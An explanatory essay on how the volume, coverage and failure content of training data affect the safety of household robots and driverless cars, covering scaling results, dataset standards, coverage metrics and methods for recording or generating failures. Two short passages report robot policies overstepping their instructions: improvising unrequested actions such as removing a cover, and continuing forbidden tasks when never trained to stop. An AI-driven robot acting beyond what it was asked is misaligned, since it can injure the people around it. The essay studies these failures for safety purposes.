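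The best sign that physical knowledge carries over to new cases comes from Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, described in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026). After seeing one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model completed ten short tasks 59 per cent of the time on average. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 per cent. In one experiment, Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead of the brush, the robot swept with it. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The closest scenes Generalist could find in the pretraining data bore little resemblance to the dustpan behaviour. The company reports that it does not yet see where the benefits of pretraining level off.

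A robot that improvises will also do things nobody asked for. Models fine-tuned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes sorted the blocks by colour or removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. In a kitchen, a robot might similarly remove the foil covering a hot dish. Generalist had already warned with GEN-1 that such behaviour is at times a liability, and suggested that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do.

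### Homes the robot has never seen

Physical Intelligence tested whether varied data help in unfamiliar homes by training versions of its π0.5 model with parts of the data removed. When trained on all the data, the robot followed instructions 94 per cent of the time in tests outside its training data. Without recordings from stationary robots placed in many other homes, the figure dropped to 33 per cent. In familiar tests it dropped much less, from 86 to 66 per cent, as one would expect if varied homes mainly help with unfamiliar situations. But removing those recordings also made the dataset smaller, so unlike the Tsinghua experiment, this one can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

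In September 2026, Figure reported a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and sent in its humanoid to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robot had learned these three chores elsewhere, but Figure collected no data in the test homes and used toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the recordings of the chores. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind trials, or 56 per cent. An otherwise identical model that was not pretrained on the filmed human activity succeeded 9 per cent of the time. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) adds that performance rose consistently as Figure used more of the filmed data.

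The comparison is a good test of pretraining because Figure changed nothing else. The supply of data is also growing quickly. When Figure announced the collection, it said people were uploading 30 minutes of video per second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, a week's raw video exceeds all the data behind GEN-0. Every 1,000 hours collected contain 116 different environments and 1,146 different objects, and Figure discards clips that are too similar to ones it already has.

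To pass a room-tidying trial, Figure's robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any trial failed if a person had to intervene for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The safety rule keeps dangerous runs out of the successes, but the total of 183 failures combines runs where someone had to stop the robot with runs where it only missed a toy.

### From fewer failures to less harm

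At 99 per cent success, a household robot doing 100 tasks a day still fails about once a day, and that failure could be a crooked towel or a scald. Expected harm therefore depends on more than the number of failures:

harm per day = failures × average harm per failure + successes × average harm per success

More data has clearly reduced the number of failures. On Generalist's three tasks, average success rose from 64 per cent with GEN-0 to 99 per cent with GEN-1, so failures fell from 36 in a hundred attempts to one. If the remaining failures are no worse than the old ones, harm from failures also falls 36-fold. A robot that rarely drops mugs will also rarely drop hot ones, so this is a strong reason to collect more data.

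The remaining failures may be more harmful on average, though, because more data removes common mistakes first and leaves a larger share from rare situations. If one in a thousand of the old failures scalded somebody and one in 28 of the new ones did, the total number of scalds would stay the same. This could happen if the robot stopped spilling tea on empty counters but still spilled it when a child grabbed its arm.

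People may also supervise a better robot less. Someone will probably stand next to a robot that fails half the time, but may leave one that fails once a day alone with the children. Better robots also tend to work faster. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 took 34. Some of that saving may come from fewer wasted movements, but an arm that moved 2.8 times as fast would carry about eight times the kinetic energy into a collision.

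These results don't include the second term in the sum, harm done during successful tasks. Finding out whether more experience makes robots safer requires counting injuries and near misses, and few such counts exist for household robots.

### Crash rates on public roads

Driverless cars provide better evidence, because their operators have to report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, used those reports to compare Waymo's robotaxis up to January 2025 with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury. At intersections, they had 96 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles in which someone was hurt (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). They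 did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash.

The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports and mileage are public. The distance was too short for a useful comparison of deaths, which occur about once every 80 million miles on American roads. Still, unlike success rates for folding boxes, these results measure harm to people in ordinary traffic.

These results cannot show how much of the improvement came from training data. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, drive only in areas the company has mapped, and can get guidance from remote staff when they are stuck. They also never drive drunk, tired or while reading a phone, so they would avoid some human crashes even with a mediocre driving policy. To isolate the effect of experience, Waymo would have to run two fleets with the same sensors, maps and streets, one of them trained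 on much less driving. That fleet could endanger people on the road.

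## The case for specifying and measuring coverage

Waymo's cars drive only where the company has mapped the streets. Many safety engineers want similar limits on where a robot will operate written down before anyone judges its training data, because data can only be adequate for particular conditions and dangers. A thousand hours of training data on carrying tea might be plenty for an office with adult staff but far too little for a family kitchen with a toddler.

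*Sufficiency of training data*, part of the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, requires developers to show that their training data sufficiently cover every operating scenario in a defined environment. The trained program must also do about as well on test data as on its training data, since a program that has memorised its training data can fail in a situation that differs only slightly. The guidance doesn't set a number for "sufficient", so each developer has to work one out based on the robot's job and what can go wrong.

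### From hazards to data requirements

The car industry has a detailed procedure for doing this. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and devotes a chapter to datasets. It doesn't cover household robots, but most of the procedure would work for them too. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the six stages of its dataset life cycle. For the arm that carries tea, they might look like this:

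| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Writes down the kitchens, lighting, drinks and people the arm will meet, lists how it could hurt someone there, and works out which recordings each hazard calls for |
| Design | Decides what to record on the real arm, what to simulate and what to label |
| Implementation | Records, cleans and labels the data |
| Verification | Checks the dataset against the requirements and lists the gaps |
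| Validation | Checks in realistic kitchens that the data suit their purpose |
| Maintenance | Adds recordings when the mugs, cameras or households change |

Engineers search for hazards during the first three stages. In a hazard and operability study, they go through the plan with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the arm, they might find that the dataset has no recordings with a child present, fewer slips with hot drinks than with cold ones, and wrong labels for what a mug contains. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident. The arm might scald someone because it moved too fast near a hand, and it might have done that because no hand comes near the mug in its dataset. Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the danger.

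ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties a dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset is incomplete if the car has to drive at night but there are no night images. Training and test data aren't independent if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both, because the test then partly measures memory. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test data revisit the same places. When researchers separated the training and test locations, programs that map roads from sensor data performed significantly worse.

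A requirement can be easy to check and still be a poor one. In a worked case, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 10,000 fully labelled images. A set of 11,000 images correctly fails if only 9,500 are fully labelled. But 10,000 fully labelled images of one empty road on a sunny afternoon would pass. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are enough for the operating domain, but the case doesn't show how.

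Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements that describe what the images contain, using the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. He starts from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that a safety analysis of the whole vehicle would tolerate. He combines this with how often signs appear, how many frames the camera takes and the car's braking distance to set a target that the system must detect a stop sign in the right place in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. He then converts this target into a minimum accuracy score that the system must reach at every listed level of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

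The images must therefore resemble those from the car's own camera and show only signs used on British roads. Labels must enclose the whole sign, even when something hides part of it. All types of sign must appear equally often, and the images must include every viable combination of the six conditions.

Hawkins checks these requirements against about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, taken on German roads. He removes signs that Britain doesn't use and merges some rare wildlife warnings into one type. He finds that heavy rain is under-represented, so he adds rainy images from a generative AI model and has people check a random sample.

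His last requirement is harder to meet than this suggests. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and the other three conditions have three each, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The collection averages only about 1,200 images per type of sign, which is too few to show every combination even once, unless many combinations are not viable. Adding images of heavy rain also doesn't guarantee an image of a damaged sign in heavy rain at dusk.

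### Counting combinations

Suppose the tea-carrying arm's operating domain has ten conditions, such as the drink, the mug, the lighting and the nearest person, with five levels each. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 20 seconds per carry, recording each combination once would take about 54,000 hours, about 15 times the length of ABC-130K, one of the largest open collections of steered robot data.

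Engineers can instead require every pair of levels from different conditions to occur together at least once. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each carry includes 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, and a few dozen well-chosen carries can cover them all.

Checking pairwise coverage would reveal that the training data has no hot drinks in daylight. Without them, a policy could learn to move gently only under yellow lamplight. A single recording of a hot drink in daylight would satisfy pairwise coverage but barely weaken the correlation between heat and lamplight, so the team also needs to set a minimum number of recordings for each pair.

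Covering every pair doesn't guarantee that any particular three-way combination appears. The dataset could include hot drinks near children, hot drinks in wet mugs, and children near wet mugs, but never a hot drink in a wet mug near a child. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions from ten, each with 125 combinations of levels, which makes 15,000 triples. Forty carries can include at most 4,800 of them. A team that suspects a dangerous three-way interaction has to request that combination explicitly.

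### Weighting the gaps by risk

To weight gaps by the harm they could cause, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose dividing the operating domain into cells, each a particular combination of conditions, and giving each cell s a weight wₛ that reflects how often it will occur and how bad the harm could be. Each cell also has a minimum number of independent recordings. If the dataset meets that minimum, cₛ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The coverage score is then

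coverage = Σ wₛcₛ / Σ wₛ

They add a separate gate for safety-critical cells, which the dataset passes only if cₛ is 1 in every one of them.

The earlier mug example shows why the gate is necessary. Suppose the developer rates the possible harm at 1 for an empty mug, 1 for a cold drink, 20 for a hot one and 100 for a hot one with a child in reach. Multiplying these ratings by the percentage of trips in each condition (70, 25, 4.9 and 0.1) gives weights of 70, 25, 98 and 10. A dataset with plenty of recordings of every condition except the last scores 193 out of 203, or 95 per cent. The last condition is so rare that leaving it out hardly affects the score, but the dataset fails the gate.

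Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot with a critical cell that combines night-time lighting, a wet floor, a crowded corridor and a wheelchair user. A hundred thousand daytime runs through empty corridors add nothing to that cell. They also recommend counting real and synthetic recordings separately, and fixing the weights in advance so that a team can't keep adjusting them until its dataset passes.

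Setting the minimum for each cell is harder. Yang and colleagues suggest using a statistical bound, such as the rule of three. Under this rule, if a robot completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 such runs give an upper bound of about 1 per cent. Runs from the same session provide less evidence than independent ones because they share lighting, calibration and an operator. If the 300 runs came from 15 sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each session, they would be equivalent to only 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 103, independent runs, and the bound would rise to about 3 per cent.

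This reasoning works for tests of a finished robot, but not for training data. Three hundred recordings of a person safely carrying tea past a child give no upper bound on how often the trained policy will fail there. A team therefore needs two counts for each critical cell, the number of recordings to train on and the number of trials the robot must pass. Yang and colleagues accept that adequate counts alone don't make a policy safe. Their hospital robot is hypothetical, and whether datasets that pass the gate produce safer robots is still an open question.

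### Aviation puts numbers on the gap

Aviation regulators have tied similar ideas to certification. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published numbered objectives for machine learning in 2024. Under DA-04, a company has to write down quality requirements for its training, validation and test data, including their completeness, representativeness and origin. DM-08 calls for a check that the test data cover the whole operating domain to the necessary level. Under LM-16, EASA expects companies to cover pairs of conditions. EASA hasn't specified how to measure completeness or how much is enough.

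A group at the German Aerospace Center has tried to measure data coverage in two case studies of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Both used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed with coverage in mind.

The first study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), describes an encounter between two aircraft by five quantities: the height difference, each aircraft's rate of climb, the seconds left until closest approach, and the system's previous piece of advice. Dividing these into bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The group reduced this to 192,000 by leaving out the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level, as it did in the simulations.

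They then removed encounters that could not lead to a near miss. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can close a gap of about 530 feet in ten seconds. If 100 feet counts as a near miss, only height differences up to about 630 feet matter ten seconds before closest approach. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

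| Combinations required | Covered by the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Nearly two million rows of data therefore covered less than 3 per cent of the relevant encounters. More than two thirds of the combinations in the data were ones the group had judged irrelevant. The analysis also listed the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

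The figure of 76,416 depends heavily on the assumption that the other aircraft flies level. Allowing for its rate of climb would multiply the 192,000 by 32, to about 6.1 million. Some encounters that the group removed as harmless could also become dangerous, for instance if the lower aircraft climbs faster than the one above it. A combination counts as covered once it contains one data point. Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that the data include the situation, not that the system behaves correctly there.

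The second study looked at proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared the data with the distribution they expected for each quantity. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the expected share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. A perfect match gives 0, and on the group's own scale 0.5 or more is a failure. For the time until closest approach, the data filled every bin and the divergence was only 0.0002. For the height difference, they filled 89.65 per cent of the bins but had a divergence of 1.0382, because most of them lay within 500 feet of zero while the group had expected a much broader spread.

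That failure is open to question. The expected distribution was an expert assumption, and Stefani and colleagues think it was partly too broad for real encounters. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA mentions as an option, but with so many rows it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly.

A close match to daily use can also be misleading about safety. The earlier dataset of 701 empty mugs, 250 cold drinks and 49 hot ones, with no child, has a divergence from daily use of about 0.006 (counting the empty bin as one in a million, as the group does), which would rate as excellent. A dataset with 250 carries in each of the four conditions includes the child but would fail, with a divergence of about 0.64. Stefani and colleagues would reject the first dataset because they require data in every bin before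 they compare proportions. Wrongly failing the second is harder to avoid, because deliberately recording extra dangerous cases makes a dataset less representative. Hawkins deals with this by balancing the data used for development but not the data used for verification.

Other measures treat each recording as a point in space. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points, can include large empty regions. Drawing a sphere around each point avoids this, but the result depends on the chosen radius, and overlapping spheres can push coverage above 100 per cent. Density estimates are better at finding thinly covered regions and work better with many conditions, according to work reviewed by Stefani and colleagues.

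### What European law asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. Developers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them. The article doesn't set a minimum coverage or prescribe a way to measure it, so developers still need an engineering procedure to show that they have complied.

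The duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Which date, if either, applies to a household robot depends on what the robot does and which product laws cover it.

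For cars and aircraft, the Act works through the rules of each sector. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as a first step, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. The numbered objectives may also change, because EASA has proposed a third issue of the paper that contains them.

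### Hazards that nobody has listed

This approach depends on the initial list of conditions and hazards. A dataset can cover every item on the list and still miss a hazard nobody listed, such as a phone cable looped through a mug's handle. Semantic hazards make the list harder to complete because people keep bringing new things home.

Aerospace researchers report the same difficulty, although their field involves far fewer kinds of object. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts usually describe the operating domain early in development, and that the description is often incomplete. The range of a single condition may be obvious, but how conditions affect one another can be almost impossible to define beforehand.

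Their remedy is to derive the operating domain from recorded data. Each recording i gets a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded conditions and falls towards 0 as conditions x become less like them. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and the conditions count as inside the domain if this exceeds a threshold. If engineers know of conditions that should be outside, the method shrinks the influence of nearby recordings until those are excluded.

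A domain built this way can capture interactions that an expert would overlook, and it could help a robot detect that it has left familiar conditions. But it can't show that the training data are complete, because the same data define what counts as complete. If no child appears in the recordings, a kitchen with a child in it is outside the domain.

A better reply from defenders of specification is to narrow the domain until people can list what matters. If the arm carries only cups with locking lids, a cable, a pet or a toddler pulling on the cup would seldom cause a scald, so the team no longer has to foresee every way tea might spill. ISO/PAS 8800 supports this approach by requiring developers to report any part of the domain in which the AI meets its safety requirements only partly or not at all. The rest of the vehicle can then compensate. In Hawkins's example, software can reject images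 that are too dark or noisy, and the car can switch to a safe state.

Restricting the conditions in which a robot operates works less well if it depends on recognising the excluded conditions. An arm that must stop whenever a child is in the room needs a child detector whose training data include children crouching behind chairs or wearing costumes. This moves the gap in coverage from the arm's dataset to the detector's, where it may be easier to fill because pictures of children are easier to record than incidents in which someone is nearly scalded.

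Each restriction also makes the robot less useful. That hardly matters for an arm with one job, and the case for specifying coverage is strong for such robots. A company selling a humanoid for any home and any chore can use the same methods to find known dangers missing from its data, but not to show that no others are missing. It could still restrict the robot chore by chore. Schäfer and Cichon, whose work Stefani and colleagues review, divide a driverless car's operating domain into small parts and build the safety argument from them. Similarly, a household robot might be allowed to fold towels in any home but carry hot drinks only in kitchens that meet a written specification.

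## The case for recording failures, danger and recovery

A dataset can cover every kitchen listed in a robot arm's specification without showing what to do when a mug of hot coffee starts to slip. Recording ten times as many flawless runs would not show it either. Some roboticists therefore care less about the number of hours or the range of conditions than about what goes wrong in the recordings and how the operator responds.

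Ye and colleagues find that developers often discard failed and nearly failed attempts, or give them only a coarse label. They want future datasets to record what led up to a failure, when it began, what caused it, how the robot and the objects changed, what the robot did to recover and whether that worked. For a spilled mug, the label "failed" would become something like "sleeve caught the handle at four seconds, grip loosened, arm lowered the mug to the counter, half the tea stayed in the mug".

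Developers can't simply add recordings of failures to the training set, because a policy that imitates all its recordings will imitate the failures too. They have to pair each failure with a better movement or use it to train something other than the policy.

### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known way of collecting corrections in 2011. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

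1. An expert does the task, and a policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included, while a computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the movement she would have made in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and goes back to step 2.

If the arm's first policy tilts the mug, the second round of data will contain tilted mugs, each paired with the turn of the wrist that straightens it. In early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions while the policy runs, because a poor policy gets into situations that a better one would never reach. After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

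Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off, and recording more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about one lap of data per round, the policy had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that imitated it often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the planner never went. DAgger's policies also got stuck there in early rounds, but the planner labelled those situations with the right action, and the policies learned to jump free.

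Step 2 carries little risk in a kart game, where a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle of it, but it is riskier with a partly trained robot arm handling hot tea. The procedure suits robots whose mistakes do little harm. *DevGRU* (2026) uses a similar procedure for a robot that navigates by camera. The researchers trained a policy on collision-free runs, let it drive through the same places and had an operator record every collision. Software then worked out the path the robot should have taken each time, and the researchers trained a new policy on both the original runs and the corrected collisions.

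Corrections of this kind are also specific to one policy. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* that the corrections cover the mistakes that policy happened to make, and may be of little use once a developer replaces it.

### Disturbing the task on purpose

In the alternative that Kshitiz and colleagues published in November 2026, one person steers the robot through a task while another, called the adversary, disrupts it. The adversary puts a packed item back on the table, blocks the space where the next one was going, or snaps two LEGO bricks back together. The operator then continues without resetting the scene or being told how to recover. The researchers took this arrangement from earlier work and call the recordings β-Data. In their simulated tasks, a program plays the adversary.

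They used the recordings to midtrain Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. Midtraining is a stage between broad pretraining and training for a particular job. Recovery often requires actions that the original instruction doesn't mention, so they labelled each stretch of a recording with what it achieved, such as packing the sugar box into the medium tray. They also gave the policy a record of its own last 120 movements, covering two to four seconds, so it could distinguish a first attempt from a retry.

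To measure what the disturbances add, they define *connected behavioural coverage*. It starts by sorting situations into abstract states, such as which container an object is in. Each labelled stretch i of a recording begins in a state uᵢ and ends in a state vᵢ. For a given number of recorded hours,

connected behavioural coverage = the number of distinct ordered pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ) with uᵢ ≠ vᵢ.

Moving an object from the large tray to the medium one counts as one transition, no matter how often it appears in the dataset, and moving it back counts as another.

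In the simulated packing task, a box of crackers can be on the table or in a small, medium or large tray. The ordinary demonstrations and β-Data both include all four states, but the ordinary demonstrations include three of the 4 × 3 = 12 possible transitions between them, while β-Data includes seven. A policy that has put the box in the wrong tray needs an example of taking it out again, and an engineer who checks only which states are covered can't tell whether the data contain one.

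With equal hours, β-Data had more transitions across all objects than the ordinary demonstrations: 85 to 54 in simulated packing, 125 to 72 in real packing and 19 to 15 in taking apart LEGO. In real packing, β-Data still had 121 transitions to 72 among the 82 states that both datasets contained, so the extra transitions did not come only from reaching new states.

The measure ignores how the robot gets from one state to another, so snatching up a tilted mug counts the same as easing it upright. It also gives every transition equal weight. Straightening a mug before it spills adds no more to the score than moving one from the counter to a shelf.

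The group then compared policies trained on roughly equal hours of each kind of data:

| Test | Ordinary demonstrations | β-Data |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 simulated packing tasks | 54.7% | 69.7% |
| Unfamiliar long packing tasks, simulated | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Real robot: one LEGO structure | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Real robot: two LEGO structures | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Real robot: packing groceries | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
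| Real robot: folding trousers | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Real robot: folding a T-shirt | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

On unfamiliar simulated tasks, 2.6 hours of β-Data gave 60.3 per cent success, slightly more than 5.2 hours of ordinary demonstrations (58.7 per cent). This is good evidence that the content of training data can matter more than its volume. With only 0.65 hours of data, though, ordinary demonstrations did better (16.5 per cent against 6.0), perhaps because a policy has to learn the task before it can benefit from recoveries.

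The improvement didn't come from the recordings alone. Without the history of recent movements, success on the unfamiliar long tasks was 41.6 per cent with β-Data and about 35 per cent with ordinary demonstrations, so the gap shrank from 18 points to about 6. The group trained each policy only once, so the exact size of the differences is somewhat uncertain. On the hardest rearrangement tasks, success was no higher than 16 per cent with either kind of data.

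In a further experiment, relevant to robots that keep learning in use, the group let the real packing robot practise with each policy until it had 20 successes to learn from. The β-Data policy took 28 attempts, with 8 failures, and the other policy took 82, with 62 failures. Afterwards, the β-Data policy's success rate had risen from 60 to 85 per cent, while the other policy's had stayed at 20 per cent. Fewer failed attempts should mean fewer broken jars, though the group did not count breakages.

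These figures all measure success, not harm. In one trial the robot drops a jar, picks it up a different way and packs it, which is the behaviour the group wanted. Had it dropped a mug of hot tea, it could have scalded someone before it recovered. In their survey of safe manipulation, Kim and colleagues accept robustness as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to reducing a hazard, and the β-Data study contains no attempt to do so.

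The collection method also leaves out some examples that safety requires. The adversary may only make changes that the operator can reverse, which rules out spills, breakages and burns. And because the operator always carries on towards the goal, the recordings teach persistence, even though an arm should stop reaching for a mug when a child is pulling on it. Teaching the arm to stop probably requires separate recordings. In the simulated handovers of *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, the policy went on completing forbidden tasks when its training left out examples of stopping. Still, many scalds must begin with a slip that the arm could have corrected, so training it to recover would very likely prevent some of them.

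### Using failures without imitating them

Recordings of failures without a recovery can train programs to predict or recognise trouble. A program that estimates the risk of a movement needs examples of movements that ended badly to learn how they differ from safe ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes collecting these examples by running a deliberately imperfect policy in LIBERO, where the simulator records exactly when objects touch. For DROID's recordings of real robots, researchers must infer contact from the arm's own sensors, so the labels are less reliable.

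*RVN-Bench* (2026) simulates collisions of mobile robots. It plans the shortest route with a clearance from obstacles smaller than the robot's radius, so that some routes end in a crash, and saves the images from just before and after. *WorldLine* (2026) makes real robots miss grasps, let objects slip and bump into things under controlled conditions, then trains a world model on the recordings. It does not label the outcomes, so the model has to learn from the video what follows a bad grasp.

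On the road, the most useful recordings may be near misses, since they show both the danger and how it was avoided, and nobody gets hurt. *SAVeD* (2025) gathers near misses and crashes from first-person videos on social media, filmed in cars with driver-assistance systems. Using these videos puts nobody at extra risk, because the events had already happened. But video alone does not record how hard the driver braked, and people probably post the most dramatic incidents, so the collection is a poor guide to how often each kind occurs.

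### Making failures out of successes

Even a careful team collects few real failures of any one kind, so several groups have tried to create more. One method alters the movements in successful demonstrations and runs them in a simulator, as in the experiments of *World Models Dream of Success*. Another uses a world model to generate video of the result.

Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, worked with a two-armed robot that picks up reels of electronic parts, passes them from one hand to the other and stacks them. They first fine-tuned a world model on real successes and failures. Then they took the movement from a failed recording, such as a hand opening too early, and inserted it into a successful recording of a different reel in a different place. The model generated what would follow. Because a movement that drops one reel may not drop another, they labelled each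 clip by what it showed. Of the 75 failure clips they selected, 69 showed the intended failure and 6 showed a different one.

They used the clips to train a failure detector. With 66 real recordings alone, it caught 28 of 36 failures in a separate session and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean runs. With the 75 clips added, it caught 33 and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but ordinary training choices mattered at least as much. A detector trained on the same real recordings with a different balance of examples caught only 21. The detector recognises a failure only while it is happening, which may be early enough to save a slipping reel but is too late for tea that has already spilled.

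Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, tested whether invented failures can teach a real robot to recover. They took successful real demonstrations and changed the movements around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, so that it closed late, closed weakly, stayed open or reached slightly to one side. A world model turned each altered movement into video. Because the researchers had introduced the error, they knew the correction. If they had shifted the gripper two steps to the left, it needed to move two steps to the right. Automatic checks rejected 41.9 per cent of the clips, which left more than 120,000 pairs of failure and correction. The researchers used these pairs to train a vision-language model to diagnose a failure and propose a correction.

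The corrections scored 81.3 per cent for accuracy on generated failures and 47.2 per cent on recordings from a real arm. When the arm carried out the corrections, it recovered from 46 per cent of its failures, compared with 36 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, proposed them. In a second test, on failures by the openly available policy OpenVLA, the rates were 40 and 30 per cent. So lessons from generated failures carry over to a real robot to some extent. It is less clear whether they beat a good general-purpose model, because each figure comes from at most 50 runs and a ten-point gap could be chance.

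Li and colleagues chose their four kinds of error partly because current world models can reproduce them reliably, so the list may not include the most dangerous errors.

A different method starts from the outcome and works back. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill, and a world model that generates only a few possible futures may miss the spill. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, make the model look for it. Their world model builds each video from random noise, and different noise gives a different future for the same movement. They adjust the noise until a vision-language model judges that the video shows a named event, such as coffee beans spilling. A penalty keeps the noise statistically ordinary so that the video stays plausible. They then look for the movement a that achieves

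minₐ max_ε C(f(ε, o, a)),

where f is the world model, o is what the robot has observed, ε is the noise and C measures how bad the outcome is. In words, the robot should choose the movement whose worst plausible future is least bad.

Searching like this raised the share of bad outcomes that the system detected from 54 to 94 per cent. When the researchers gave less weight in training to movements with bad imagined futures, a VLA's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent. That rate again measures completed tasks, but the named event can be a collision or a spill onto somebody's hand, so the method could target harm directly. The world model also determines which futures count as plausible, so if its training data contain no spills, changing the noise may never produce a realistic one.

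### Danger that nobody should stage

Nobody should stage a toddler grabbing at hot tea, even though recording such an event is the obvious way to teach a robot arm how to respond. Sinha and colleagues warn that building a representative set of unsafe situations may itself endanger people and robots, and that researchers have barely examined this trade-off. Leaving those situations out protects the people who collect the data but shifts the risk to the families who later buy the robot.

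Felix and Yanase reply that developers can generate rare and dangerous situations instead of staging them, and should include them from pretraining onwards. No child can get burned in a simulation, and a developer can repeat the scene ten thousand times with different mugs, heights and reaching speeds. This answer is convincing for some dangers, such as the arm crossing the child's path, which is largely a matter of geometry that simulators handle well.

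Simulators are less trustworthy about what happens on contact, and Felix and Yanase concede that simulation never fully matches reality. Learned world models add a circular problem, because they learn about failure from the same success-heavy recordings whose gaps they are supposed to fill. *MiraBench* tested 12 model configurations by keeping the scene fixed and changing the movement so that the task ought to fail. The tendency to predict success anyway was widespread. Larger models did not reliably follow the commanded movement better, and realistic-looking video was a poor sign that the outcome was right, which is a concern for anyone who checks generated clips by eye. A set of generated near-spills could teach the arm that jerking a full mug is harmless, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that a policy can keep such errors after it has stopped using the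 model.

Developers therefore still need to record real failures, if only to correct the models that generate synthetic ones. Santhosh and colleagues fine-tuned their world model on real drops before using it to generate new ones. For a household arm, many of these recordings would be cheap and safe to make with plastic cups and cold water.

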